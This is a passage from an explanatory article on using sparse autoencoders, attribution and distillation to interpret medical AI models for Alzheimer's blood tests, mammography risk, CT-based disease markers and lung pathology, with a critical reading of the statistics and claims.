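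*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes of the model, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The model learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for one DNA letter or one methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier and trained it on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Pleiades turns each DNA fragment into an embedding. The classifier merges these into one embedding per genome region, then merges the regions into one embedding for the whole person and uses that to make its prediction.

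The 81 people supplied more than 30 billion fragments. But each person's fragments all share one diagnosis, so the study has only 81 examples to learn about the disease from.

### Probing: what information is present

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known property from an embedding. If it succeeds, the embedding contains information about that property. Goodfire's probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately.

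This doesn't show that the classifier uses length. Pleiades learned to predict the next token in a sequence, and for cell-free DNA that may require tracking the fragment's length. The embeddings could therefore encode length even if length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. To find out what the classifier uses, Goodfire first had to break the embeddings into parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

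Goodfire did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a method that other teams have applied to CT scans, laboratory tests and tissue slides. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes an activation for each of many possible features and keeps only the strongest. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original embedding from those few. If $x$ is the embedding, then

$$a = W_e(x - b) + c \qquad z = \text{TopK}(a) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,z + b$$

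Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of weights, and $b$ and $c$ are lists of offsets. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the embedding and its copy:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, (2.0, 1.2, 1.7), and the SAE has four features and keeps two. For simplicity, the offsets are zero and each feature has the same weights in the encoder and decoder. To get a feature's activation, the encoder multiplies each number in the embedding by the feature's corresponding weight and adds the results.

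| Feature | Weights | Activation | After the top-2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1.20 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1.70 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The decoder adds 2.00 times A's weights to 2.08 times D's weights, which gives the copy (2.00, 1.248, 1.664). The loss is 0.048² + 0.036² = 0.0036. If the decoder used A and C instead, the copy would be (2.00, 0, 1.70) and the loss would be 1.44. Feature D is useful because it captures two numbers that rise together. If they rise together in short fragments, D will be active mainly in short fragments, and a person reading those fragments can work out what D represents.

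Without the top-k rule, the SAE could copy every embedding by using all its features at once, and individual features might not have a clear meaning. Goodfire used a variant called BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), which applies the limit to a whole batch rather than to each fragment separately. With 100 fragments and $k = 2$, it keeps the 200 largest activations in the batch, so a complicated fragment can have more active features than a simple one.

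### Attribution: what the classifier uses

Goodfire then used gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's prediction. A common version multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the disease score $y$ changes with it:

$$A_j = z_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}$$

In the example, features A and D have similar activations. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of D but only 0.01 for each unit of A, D's attribution is 1.04 and A's is 0.02. A probe would find both features in the embedding, but the classifier depends almost entirely on D.

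Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance on Alzheimer's, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, though they may also respond to something else that varies with length. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to a feature and may not accurately predict the effect of removing it entirely. A more direct check is to set the nine features to zero and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, written for potential customers, Goodfire mentions removing the main signals to look for subtler ones, but gives no results.

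The researchers also plotted the embeddings in three dimensions, where they follow a U-shaped curve as fragment length increases. They think the model represents some lengths with special precision, notably 147 and 167 base pairs, but they describe 167 inconsistently, as a point of minimum curvature in one place and as a peak in another. The plot adds little evidence that length matters for Alzheimer's, because a model could learn the usual sizes of DNA fragments without data from any patients.

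### Eleven measures out of 2,478

In the next step, distillation, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measures per person. For each of the seven measures, Goodfire then replaced a region's value with its rank among the same person's regions. If all the fragments in one sample are five base pairs longer than in another, the ranks of the medians are the same in both.

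To choose among the candidates, they drew 100 bootstrap samples. Each consists of people picked at random from the training set, with replacement, so some people appear several times and more than a third do not appear at all. Eleven measures passed the selection procedure in at least 90 of the 100 samples. The researchers put these into a logistic regression, which gives the probability $p$ of Alzheimer's from the ranks $r_1$ to $r_{11}$:

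$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r_1 + \dots + \beta_{11} r_{11}$$

Selection had to be strict because, with 2,478 candidates, about 124 would pass a test at the usual 5% threshold even if fragment length had no connection with the disease. But all the bootstrap samples come from the same people, so if the patients differed from the controls by chance or because of how a clinic handled their blood, the difference would appear in nearly every sample. The regression also had to estimate 11 weights from about 40 patients, when a common rule of thumb is at least ten patients per weight.

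The researchers therefore used 25 new people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA. They built other classifiers the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Signals in the classifier | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
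| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Distillation can test whether a pattern extracted from a model carries information about the disease, but it is a weaker test of whether the model relies on that pattern. Goodfire trained its regression on diagnoses, not on Pleiades' predictions, and does not report how often the regression and Pleiades agree about individual people. The colon cancer researchers did measure how well their tissue clusters explained the network's scores. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* reports an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.83 for the full Pleiades classifier, close to that of the combined regression. But it does not establish that both figures come from the same patients, and two models with equal AUCs can make different mistakes.

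### What 25 people can show

The intervals are wide because the sample is small. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, each patient would determine a twelfth of the AUC, and moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by about 0.08. The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the measures probably do better than guessing in people like these. But the true AUC could be 0.6, which would be nearly useless in a clinic, or 0.9, which would be excellent. By a standard approximation, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take about 330 people, half of them patients.

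The data do not establish that fragment length works better than methylation. The two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. A paired test could still detect a difference, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people, but Goodfire reports no such test. The rise from 0.78 to 0.84 when other signals are added could easily be chance. The low score for cell type is just as uncertain, and other researchers are still pursuing that signal. Hill, Pollard and colleagues, in *Native Methylation Sequencing for Detection and Monitoring of Alzheimer's Disease*, are developing a blood test based on DNA from nerve cells.

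Goodfire also ran the combined classifier on data from people with Parkinson's disease, where the AUC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). Its researchers see this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. The result makes it less likely that the classifier detects brain disease in general, but a classifier that doesn't work outside the Oxford samples would also have an AUC of about 0.5. A better test of specificity would include Alzheimer's patients and Parkinson's patients from the same clinics, with blood collected in the same way.

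### Could blood handling explain the result?

How a laboratory handles a blood sample can change the fragment lengths it measures. White blood cells in the tube gradually break open and release long strands of DNA. The longer the laboratory waits before separating the plasma, the more of this DNA gets into it. If the delay differed between patients' and controls' samples, a classifier could learn to detect the delay instead of the disease.

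Ranking the regions within each person gives some protection, but it cancels only changes that affect all regions equally. The 11 measures come from some regions linked to nerve cells and others linked to immune cells, and DNA leaking from white blood cells might well affect the two groups differently.

The OPTIMA result is some evidence against this explanation, since an accidental difference in sample handling in the first cohort would help prediction in the second only if it had also occurred there. But OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so both cohorts come from the same city and may have had their samples collected in similar ways. Goodfire reports that patients and controls in the training set were well matched for age and sex, but does not compare how long their samples waited before processing or which tubes the clinics used. A laboratory could test the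 effect cheaply by splitting fresh blood samples, processing the halves after different delays and calculating the 11 measures for each half.

### Goodfire's claims and the larger studies

Goodfire's promotional page *Life Sciences* calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. It also describes the classifier as validated on an independent cohort and better than earlier classes of biomarker. In the more careful research post, the researchers call the work an early proof of concept, say that the effects need validation in larger and more diverse groups, and warn that fragment length may be predictive only because of a confounder. This description fits the data better. Even the customer story makes the clinical promise conditional on validation.

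The "earlier classes" also include only the methylation and cell-type signals in cell-free DNA. Doctors already have better-tested blood tests for Alzheimer's, which measure proteins. *FDA clears 2 new Alzheimer's blood tests* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the FDA had cleared four by August 2026, all for people with symptoms and none as a stand-alone diagnosis. In research cohorts, tests for one of these proteins, p-tau217, identify amyloid deposits in the brain with AUCs of about 0.95. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.78, because Goodfire's training labels were clinical diagnoses. A DNA test would still have to add something to the protein tests, and it might. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that the full Pleiades model had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when combined with protein markers. GEN does not define "success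 rate", and it repeats the finding about fragments without the sample size.

Goodfire wrote in January 2026 that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The abstract of a later paper on the model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but no Alzheimer's result.

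Prima Mente is also sponsoring a study called SANDBOX, which aims to enrol 1,000 patients referred to British memory clinics. The Health Research Authority's registration, *Project SANDBOX*, lists epigenetic markers (a category that includes methylation) among the blood tests but does not mention fragment length. If the researchers do measure fragment length, SANDBOX would be a demanding test. According to NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page, the study is open only to people aged 50 or over who are waiting for an assessment and have no dementia diagnosis, and these are the people for whom a doctor would want the blood test. The blood collection will probably also differ from Oxford's, since MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025) describes new kits that preserve samples at room temperature. NHS Lothian's page listed the Edinburgh site as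 still in setup, with a start date of September 2026.

### A breast cancer model reduced to left–right differences

Researchers at Duke University and their colleagues had already tried distillation on a much larger sample. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) simplified Mirai, a network that uses mammograms to predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. Mirai's developers had trained it on 56,786 patients, and external validation covered 62,185 patients at seven sites.

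The Duke team made the finding by accident. Mirai needs images of both breasts, but some public datasets have only one, so the team used a mirror image for the other. Mirai then rated everyone as low risk. It did the same when the researchers used mirror images in complete examinations, even for patients with lesions that needed attention. This is more direct evidence than attribution, because the researchers removed the differences between the breasts and saw the predictions change. However, perfectly symmetrical breasts are unnatural, and Mirai might respond to them in odd ways.

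AsymMirai keeps the first part of Mirai, which turns each mammogram into a grid of features, and replaces the rest with a comparison. It calculates how much the left and right grids differ at each location. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model that builds on AsymMirai, does this by flipping the right grid to match the left and computing

$$D(h,w) = \sqrt{\sum_c \left(L_{c,h,w} - R^F_{c,h,w}\right)^2}$$

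Here $L$ is the left grid, $R^F$ is the flipped right grid, and the sum runs over all features $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$. AsymMirai finds the area with the largest difference in each of the two standard views and averages the two values to get a risk score.

| Cancer within | Patients | AUC of Mirai | AUC of AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
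| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

AsymMirai therefore kept about 76% to 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing. The one-year figures may partly reflect cancers that were already present. The two models' confidence intervals overlap in every row, but all the differences are statistically significant, because both models scored the same patients and the researchers used a paired test.

The comparison somewhat favours AsymMirai because it was trained on other patients from the same Emory University dataset, whereas Mirai was trained on data from elsewhere. AsymMirai might therefore lose more accuracy at a new hospital. Both models also did worse in African American patients. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for them and 0.73 for White patients, which Donnelly and colleagues attribute to the small share of African American patients in Mirai's original training data.

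Left–right differences explain only part of what Mirai does. The correlation between AsymMirai's scores and Mirai's was about 0.7, so one accounts for roughly half the variation in the other. Some of that agreement may come from the layers the two models share. According to *Mammo-FM* (2025), AsymMirai learned from cancer diagnoses, not from Mirai's scores. Goodfire's regression likewise learned from diagnoses and not from Pleiades. *Mammo-FM* presents a version that trains on both diagnoses and the complex model's scores, which pushes the simple model to imitate the complex one.

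Since AsymMirai marks the area that led to each score, a radiologist can spot some of its mistakes. In several women without cancer, the difference it marked came from an implant missing from one image, poor positioning or harmless calcium deposits. The researchers also found an AUC of 0.92 for three-year risk in 183 patients for whom the model had marked nearly the same place in successive examinations. This figure is much less reliable than it looks, because they identified the subgroup after the fact and, by their count, only five of the 549 patients who met the criterion developed cancer.

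AsymMirai's measure also depends on a network, because it compares features that Mirai computes. Donnelly and colleagues note that the result is not equivalent to the asymmetry that radiologists already record, and nobody can yet measure it with a ruler or by eye. In contrast, any laboratory that sequences cell-free DNA can measure fragment length without a network by counting the base pairs.

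## Disease markers from abdominal CT scans and laboratory tests

Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study one disease. In November 2026, Robbie Holland and colleagues at Stanford used an SAE to look for markers of 141 diseases. Their software, described in *Glyph*, extracts features from foundation models, tests each one against patients' later diagnoses and repeats the tests at other hospitals. A language model then tries to name the features. Doctors already know many of the markers the software found. The most widely predictive marker, an image feature labelled I87, has no adequate description.

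### From scans to features

The discovery data came from Stanford's main hospital and covered 20,391 abdominal CT scans of 14,652 patients. For each scan, the researchers also collected the radiologist's written findings and the patient's laboratory results from the previous year. They turned each kind of data into embeddings with a separate foundation model. They used the CT model from *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) for the scans, a general-purpose text model for the reports, and a small model they trained themselves on the laboratory results.

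Three SAEs then rewrote the embeddings, each using at most 40 of its 8,192 features at a time. The team chose a "Matryoshka" design, in which the first 128 features must rebuild the embedding as well as they can alone, as must the first 512, and so on. This pushes broad findings into the early features and finer distinctions into the later ones. The three SAEs used 4,285 features in total. Feature labels begin with I for images, R for reports and L for laboratory results.

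The outcomes came from hospital diagnosis codes, which the researchers grouped into conditions. They ranked 1,278 conditions by how well the embeddings predicted them at Stanford, reviewed the top 150 and dropped nine that were vague or administrative. The other 141 are therefore unusually predictable, and the results may not extend to other diseases.

A scan counted as a case if the first diagnosis came one to four years later, and as a control if the patient had no such diagnosis and at least four years of follow-up. A scan from a patient who died two years later could therefore be a case but never a control, so any sign of a short life expectancy may seem to predict many unrelated diagnoses. The study does not discuss this problem.

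### Correcting for 604,185 tests

With 4,285 features and 141 diagnoses, there were 604,185 pairs to test. For each pair, the researchers calculated the factor by which the odds of the diagnosis change when the feature is one standard deviation stronger. If no feature had any connection with any disease, the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 30,000 false positives:

$$604{,}185 \times 0.05 \approx 30{,}209$$

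The team counted only features that raise the odds, which would halve this number to about 15,100, still more than three times the number of associations they reported.

They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{604{,}185} \approx 8.28 \times 10^{-8}$$

The chance that at least one of $m$ tests gives a false positive is at most $m$ times the chance for a single test. With the new threshold, the chance of any false positive among the 604,185 tests is therefore at most 5%. This holds even if the tests overlap, as they do here because many features describe similar findings. But the correction also discards many weak but real associations.

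| Source of features | Features | Tests | Significant associations | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 3,315 | 467,415 | 858 | 0.18% |
| CT images | 343 | 48,363 | 2,251 | 4.65% |
| Laboratory results | 627 | 88,407 | 1,354 | 1.53% |
| Total | 4,285 | 604,185 | 4,463 | 0.74% |

The 4,463 associations involved 397 features, which the team kept for further study. Image features passed the threshold far more often than report features, possibly because Merlin's developers trained it on scans paired with diagnosis codes. Its embeddings may therefore already reflect the kinds of categories Holland's team tested.

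Bonferroni's correction deals only with chance, and these first regressions did not adjust for anything, even age. In *GeoSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to brain MRI, nearly every feature appeared to be related to Alzheimer's disease without an adjustment for age, because both the features and the diagnosis correlate with age. For example, if age has a correlation of 0.6 with a feature and 0.5 with the diagnosis, age alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3 between the feature and the diagnosis.

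### Replication at other hospitals

The researchers froze the foundation models and SAEs and applied them to three groups of new patients.

| Held-out cohort | Patients | Scans | Associations replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients at the same Stanford hospital | 3,667 | 5,137 | 3,095 of 4,463 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 25,803 | 3,314 of 4,463 (74.3%) |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals | 6,085 | 14,199 | 1,701 of 3,109 (54.7%) |

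(Few of the Mayo patients had laboratory results, so the team tested only image and report features there.)

The replication test used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no greater than $0.05 \times k/m$. Every association up to that rank passes, and on average no more than about 5% of those that pass should be false. In the first cohort, this put the cut-off at 0.0346. A false association would pass in the right direction less than 2% of the time, so chance cannot explain a replication rate of 69.3%.

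The individual p-values are less trustworthy. The team treated every scan as independent, although the Mayo patients averaged more than two scans each. This makes the results look more certain than they are. Some outcomes were also very rare. A report feature for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and swollen veins predicted liver cancer in all four datasets, with odds ratios from 1.64 to 2.55, but only 29, 4, 6 and 27 scans in those datasets were followed by liver cancer. The published p-value for the dataset with four such scans is about one in eight million, but the formula used to calculate it assumes many cases.

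Differences in how hospitals assign diagnosis codes probably explain some of the failures to replicate. A feature for metastatic cancer predicted 32 diagnoses at Stanford. About four in five of these associations replicated in each of the first two cohorts, but none did at Mayo, a difference the researchers attribute to coding practices. Hospitals can also record a code late, so some "future" diseases may already have been present when the patient was scanned.

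Most of the patterns that replicated make medical sense. For example, a build-up of urea in the blood predicted dialysis and kidney transplants. But abnormal cholesterol, an established cause of heart disease, did not emerge as a major risk marker for it. The researchers suspect that widespread statin use hid the effect. A search like this can therefore miss a real cause if doctors already treat it.

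### Adjusting for cirrhosis

Cirrhosis often leads to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and it also raises the risk of liver cancer. Ascites can therefore predict liver cancer even if the fluid has no effect on the cancer. Invented figures for 10,000 people show this:

| | People | Later liver cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis and ascites | 500 | 20 |
| Cirrhosis, no ascites | 500 | 20 |
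| Ascites, no cirrhosis | 500 | 1 |
| Neither | 8,500 | 17 |

Liver cancer develops in 2.1% of people with ascites and 0.4% of those without. But among people with cirrhosis, the rate is the same with or without ascites, and this is also true among people without cirrhosis.

With one yes-or-no confounder, anyone can check this by comparing the rows. Holland's team had to adjust for many confounders at once, so they used double machine learning. It works as follows:

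1. Divide the data into five groups and set one aside.
2. On the other four, train one model to predict liver cancer from the confounders, and another to predict ascites from the same confounders.
3. Apply both models to the group set aside, and subtract the predictions from the actual values. The differences are called residuals.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn.
5. Test whether people with more ascites than expected also have more liver cancer than expected.

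If $\tilde{d}_i$ is person $i$'s residual for ascites and $\tilde{y}_i$ the residual for cancer, the simplest version estimates the adjusted association as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{y}_i}{\sum_i \tilde{d}_i^{\,2}}$$

In the example, half of the people with cirrhosis have ascites, so their ascites residuals are +0.5 or −0.5. Twenty people with cancer have each value, so their residuals sum to zero. Among people without cirrhosis, one in 18 has ascites. The one person with both cancer and ascites has a residual of +17/18, and the 17 others with cancer have −1/18 each, so these also sum to zero. The predicted risks drop out because the ascites residuals of everyone in each group sum to zero. The total is therefore zero, which means ascites adds nothing to the prediction once cirrhosis is known.

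Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, explain why the method needs both models and the five groups. Subtracting the predictions from both sides makes the result less sensitive to small errors in either model. Making each person's predictions with models trained on other people prevents overfitting from distorting the estimate. *Glyph* uses a more complicated version for yes-or-no outcomes, with predictions from collections of small decision trees.

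The confounders were age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol use, smoking and up to ten other features. After adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained significant at Stanford. The image feature for ascites kept only one of its ten associations with liver conditions, while the cirrhosis feature kept six of nine, including the one with liver cancer. So the adjustment seems to remove at least some signs of general illness.

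### Why adjustment does not show cause

Like other statistical adjustments, double machine learning cannot remove bias from unmeasured confounders, as *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) points out. Holland and colleagues say they could have missed confounders such as medication and genetic factors.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create an association. Suppose two unrelated diseases both cause weight loss. Among people who have lost weight, those without the first disease are more likely to have the second, so the two diseases appear to be linked. Weight loss here is a collider, a variable that two others influence. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, found in simulations that a few such "bad controls" can seriously bias the method's estimates. Software that picks variables for their strong correlations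 is likely to pick colliders. *Glyph* chooses its extra confounders automatically from the features most strongly associated with each outcome.

Every patient in the study had an abdominal CT, usually because a doctor suspected a problem. This entry requirement could act as a collider, because two conditions that each lead to a scan can be associated among scanned patients even if they are unrelated in the general population. The researchers acknowledge that this selection probably affected the associations and their size, and they suggest repeating the work in broader groups.

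The team also had to decide which features not to adjust for. If ascites leads to an infection, and the infection leads to a later illness, adjusting for the infection would hide part of the effect of ascites. The team therefore did not adjust for any feature whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more. They chose this threshold by inspecting examples and report that the results were sensitive to it.

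This rule can also exclude the most important confounders, because a confounder has to be correlated with the feature. For an enlarged spleen, it excluded liver disease, a likely cause. The association between an enlarged spleen and later liver cancer remained after the automatic adjustment in all four datasets, but weakened when the researchers added cirrhosis and other liver findings by hand. The 26.8% are therefore better treated as associations worth checking than as independent markers.

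It is also unclear which adjustments the team made. In their methods, they write that they did not adjust image features for report features or the reverse. But in their results, they describe adjusting ascites, an image feature, for cirrhosis, a report feature.

### Comparison with 411 published markers

To find out whether the features add to existing knowledge, the researchers had an AI agent screen 342,647 papers for markers of 21 outcomes. They reconstructed 411 markers, about 20 per outcome, from 293 representative studies. For each outcome, they trained one model on these markers plus age, sex and race, and a second that also had ten *Glyph* features. They tested both on the other Stanford patients and on patients from the community hospital.

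| Outcome | AUC with published markers | AUC with *Glyph* features added |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 outcomes | 0.749 | 0.774 |
| Sepsis | 0.673 | 0.706 |
| Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction | 0.824 | 0.854 |
| Dementia | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.840 | 0.842 |

The average gain is modest, and there was no significant gain for dementia or Alzheimer's disease. The comparison also favours *Glyph*. Its ten features per outcome came from a pool of 4,285, and the team selected them partly by how well they predicted that outcome at Stanford. The published markers came from other researchers' studies of other patients, and the team had to approximate some of the measurements. The team also included markers only from papers that had appeared in a leading journal or had at least 50 citations, which works against recent discoveries.

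In a second comparison, meant to be fairer, the researchers took up to ten of the best published markers for each outcome. *Glyph* features still replicated more often, at 64.8% against 41.2%. But selection favored *Glyph* much more, because its best features were chosen from thousands and the published markers from only about 20. When the researchers used diagnosis codes that corresponded to the *Glyph* features, 54.8% replicated, and the difference from *Glyph* was not statistically significant.

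Several of the features that improved the heart failure model describe ordinary blood results, such as low blood counts or a build-up of urea, which doctors can measure without a foundation model. A useful control would be to select ten laboratory values per outcome from the same Stanford data and add them to the published markers instead of the SAE features. If they improved the predictions as much, the gain would come from searching the data and not from the SAEs.

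### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature, the team gave a language model data from 20 patients in whom the feature was strong and 20 in whom it was absent or nearly absent. The model wrote one sentence describing what set the first group apart. To test this description, the team gave the model the sentence and data from 40 new patients in random order, half of whom had the feature, and asked it to identify which ones did. The team accepted the name if the model classified at least 75% of the patients correctly.

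Among the features tested, 88.6% of the report features passed, compared with 52.5% of the image features. For image features, the model was given the radiologists' reports but not the scans, so it had little chance of naming a pattern that radiologists do not write down.

A name can pass this test and still be too vague. "Advanced liver disease" might separate patients with ascites from patients without it, but it would poorly describe a feature that responds only to ascites. Holland and colleagues suggest comparing patients who have the feature with similar patients who do not. Some features mix several findings. One responds to low calcium or a high count of certain white blood cells, and the researchers cannot tell whether such mixtures come from the foundation model, the SAE or conditions that often occur together.

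Automatic naming had mixed results in other studies from 2026. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) showed a model images from CT and MRI scans and asked it to pick the right description of each feature from five options. It chose correctly for 141 of 250 features from a biomedical foundation model and 170 of 250 from a general-purpose one, where guessing would average 50. But the study tested only the features that already seemed most likely to have a single meaning, and it excluded scans showing disease.

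In *MEDCONCEPT*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) studied features from Merlin, the CT model *Glyph* also uses. They named each feature by finding the medical term with the most similar embedding, then had a language model compare the names with the patient's report. In a typical scan from one dataset, the report supported the names of only about a third of the 25 strongest features. In another dataset, it supported less than a tenth. Some of the unsupported names may still be right, since radiologists leave many findings out of their reports.

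*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that features from a health-record model matched diagnosis codes held back for testing. It also measures how altering features inside the model affects activity later in the network. Such tests provide stronger evidence that a model uses a feature than a correlation with later disease does. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) finds that a health-record model represents patients differently depending on the prediction task, so one list of features may not explain all of a model's predictions.

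A name that passes a test is also weak evidence that the SAE has found a natural unit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had part of the system fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

### When radiologists looked at the scans

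One feature without an acceptable name, I76, was associated with later pneumonia and sepsis. Radiologists saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel in scans where the feature was strong. This fits earlier evidence that a blocked bowel can let bacteria escape into the rest of the body. The language model failed to name the feature because the reports had not described the pattern consistently.

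The radiologists' description is plausible, but *Glyph* does not report a blind test of it. Ludwig and Mullainathan's warning about ink blots applies here, since the radiologists knew they were looking for something the scans had in common. A second group could try to pick out I76 scans from a shuffled set using only the written description, as the pathologists did with patches of tumour beside fat.

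### I87, a pattern without a description

I87 was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and these covered all 11 disease groups. Of the 96 associations, 91 replicated in the other Stanford patients, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at Mayo. After the automatic adjustment, 52 remained at Stanford, again the most of any feature.

The researchers call I87 an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning one that involves the liver and bile ducts. It correlates most strongly with previous gallbladder removal, and more weakly with cirrhosis, high pressure in the liver's main vein, and liver transplants. To locate the pattern, they covered small cubes of 15 high-scoring scans with a uniform grey and measured how much the I87 score fell. Like a saliency map, this method can't identify what the pattern is, but it showed that the important regions were the veins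 leading to the liver from the spleen and bowel, the spleen, the liver itself and the first part of the small intestine.

They then checked whether known conditions could explain its predictions. For each diagnosis, they calculated patients' risk from clinical factors and liver findings, then split the patients into lower-risk and higher-risk halves. I87 was still associated with heart attacks in several of these subgroups. For other diagnoses, the result depended on the subgroup and the factors included. The team also followed each patient until diagnosis, death or the end of follow-up, and found that patients with stronger I87 remained free of disease for less time. This analysis includes people who died early without a diagnosis, so the rule for choosing controls cannot fully explain the association.

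Holland and colleagues suggest that Merlin may have learned an unrecognised sign of disease throughout the body. But I87 might partly measure the timing of the scan or how well the heart pumps, since both affect how bright veins look after dye is injected. The study does not report adjusting for either. I87 might also combine several known findings that each predict different diseases.

I87 also might not reappear if someone trained the SAE again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on language models with different random starting values. In one case, only 30% of the features matched. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, as *Glyph*'s do, were more sensitive to the starting values than an older type. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a feature can disappear without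 its information being lost, because a new SAE may divide the same part of the embedding differently. The replications at other hospitals did not test whether I87 would reappear, since they all used the same frozen SAE. Retraining the SAE several times would show whether I87 returns as one feature, splits into several or disappears.

I87 has therefore reached only the second of the five steps from model to clinic. Researchers have isolated a pattern, but nobody can measure it without Merlin and the SAE, so it is not yet a candidate finding. The team has released the software and the trained SAE, so other hospitals can calculate I87 for their own scans. They could then give radiologists pairs of scans that are alike in age, liver disease and timing of the dye but differ in I87, and test whether the radiologists can learn to tell the two scans in each pair apart.

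## Lung cancer slides and EGFR mutations

In June 2026, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues at the University of Washington and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find out how a model detects a treatable EGFR mutation from slides of lung tumours. Two of the features they extracted show a cell shape that pathologists call hobnail. Their paper, *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, describes this shape as a "previously unrecognized biomarker" of the mutation, but pathologists had published on hobnail cells and the same mutation at least 17 years earlier.

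### Why the mutation matters

The *EGFR* gene encodes a cell-surface receptor that triggers growth, and some mutations keep the receptor permanently active. Drugs such as gefitinib and osimertinib block the receptor. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlation analysis on epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutations and clinicopathological characteristics* that these drugs hold back advanced lung cancer with an EGFR mutation for longer than standard chemotherapy does. The mutation is therefore a predictive marker. It occurs in roughly 15% to 70% of lung adenocarcinomas, the most common type of lung cancer, and more often in women, non-smokers and people of Asian origin.

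Laboratories usually test for the mutation by sequencing the tumour's DNA, which takes two to three weeks. A rapid test takes three to five days but misses some mutations. Both tests use up biopsy tissue, which may be scarce, whereas the stained slide already exists.

*Real world deployment of a fine tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) describes a model that predicts EGFR mutations from lung cancer slides. Its developers assembled 8,461 slides, and the model reached an AUC of 0.847 on internal data and 0.870 on slides from other centres. In a silent trial, where the model scored new patients' slides without affecting their care, the AUC was 0.890. The developers calculated that the model could cut the number of rapid tests by up to 43% without lowering performance below the current standard.

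These results don't show which features of a slide the model uses. Kim and colleagues studied this question in a different classifier, which they trained on lung adenocarcinoma slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), so their explanation may not apply to the model in the silent trial.

### Turning one feature up

Their method, PICASSO, combines an SAE with an image generator. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* had already applied an SAE to a pathology model in 2024. PICASSO works on a much larger scale, with more than 120 million training patches from 32 types of cancer, and it lets people see what happens to the tissue when one feature changes:

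1. A foundation model called Virchow2 turns a patch of tissue 128 micrometres wide into an embedding of 1,280 numbers.
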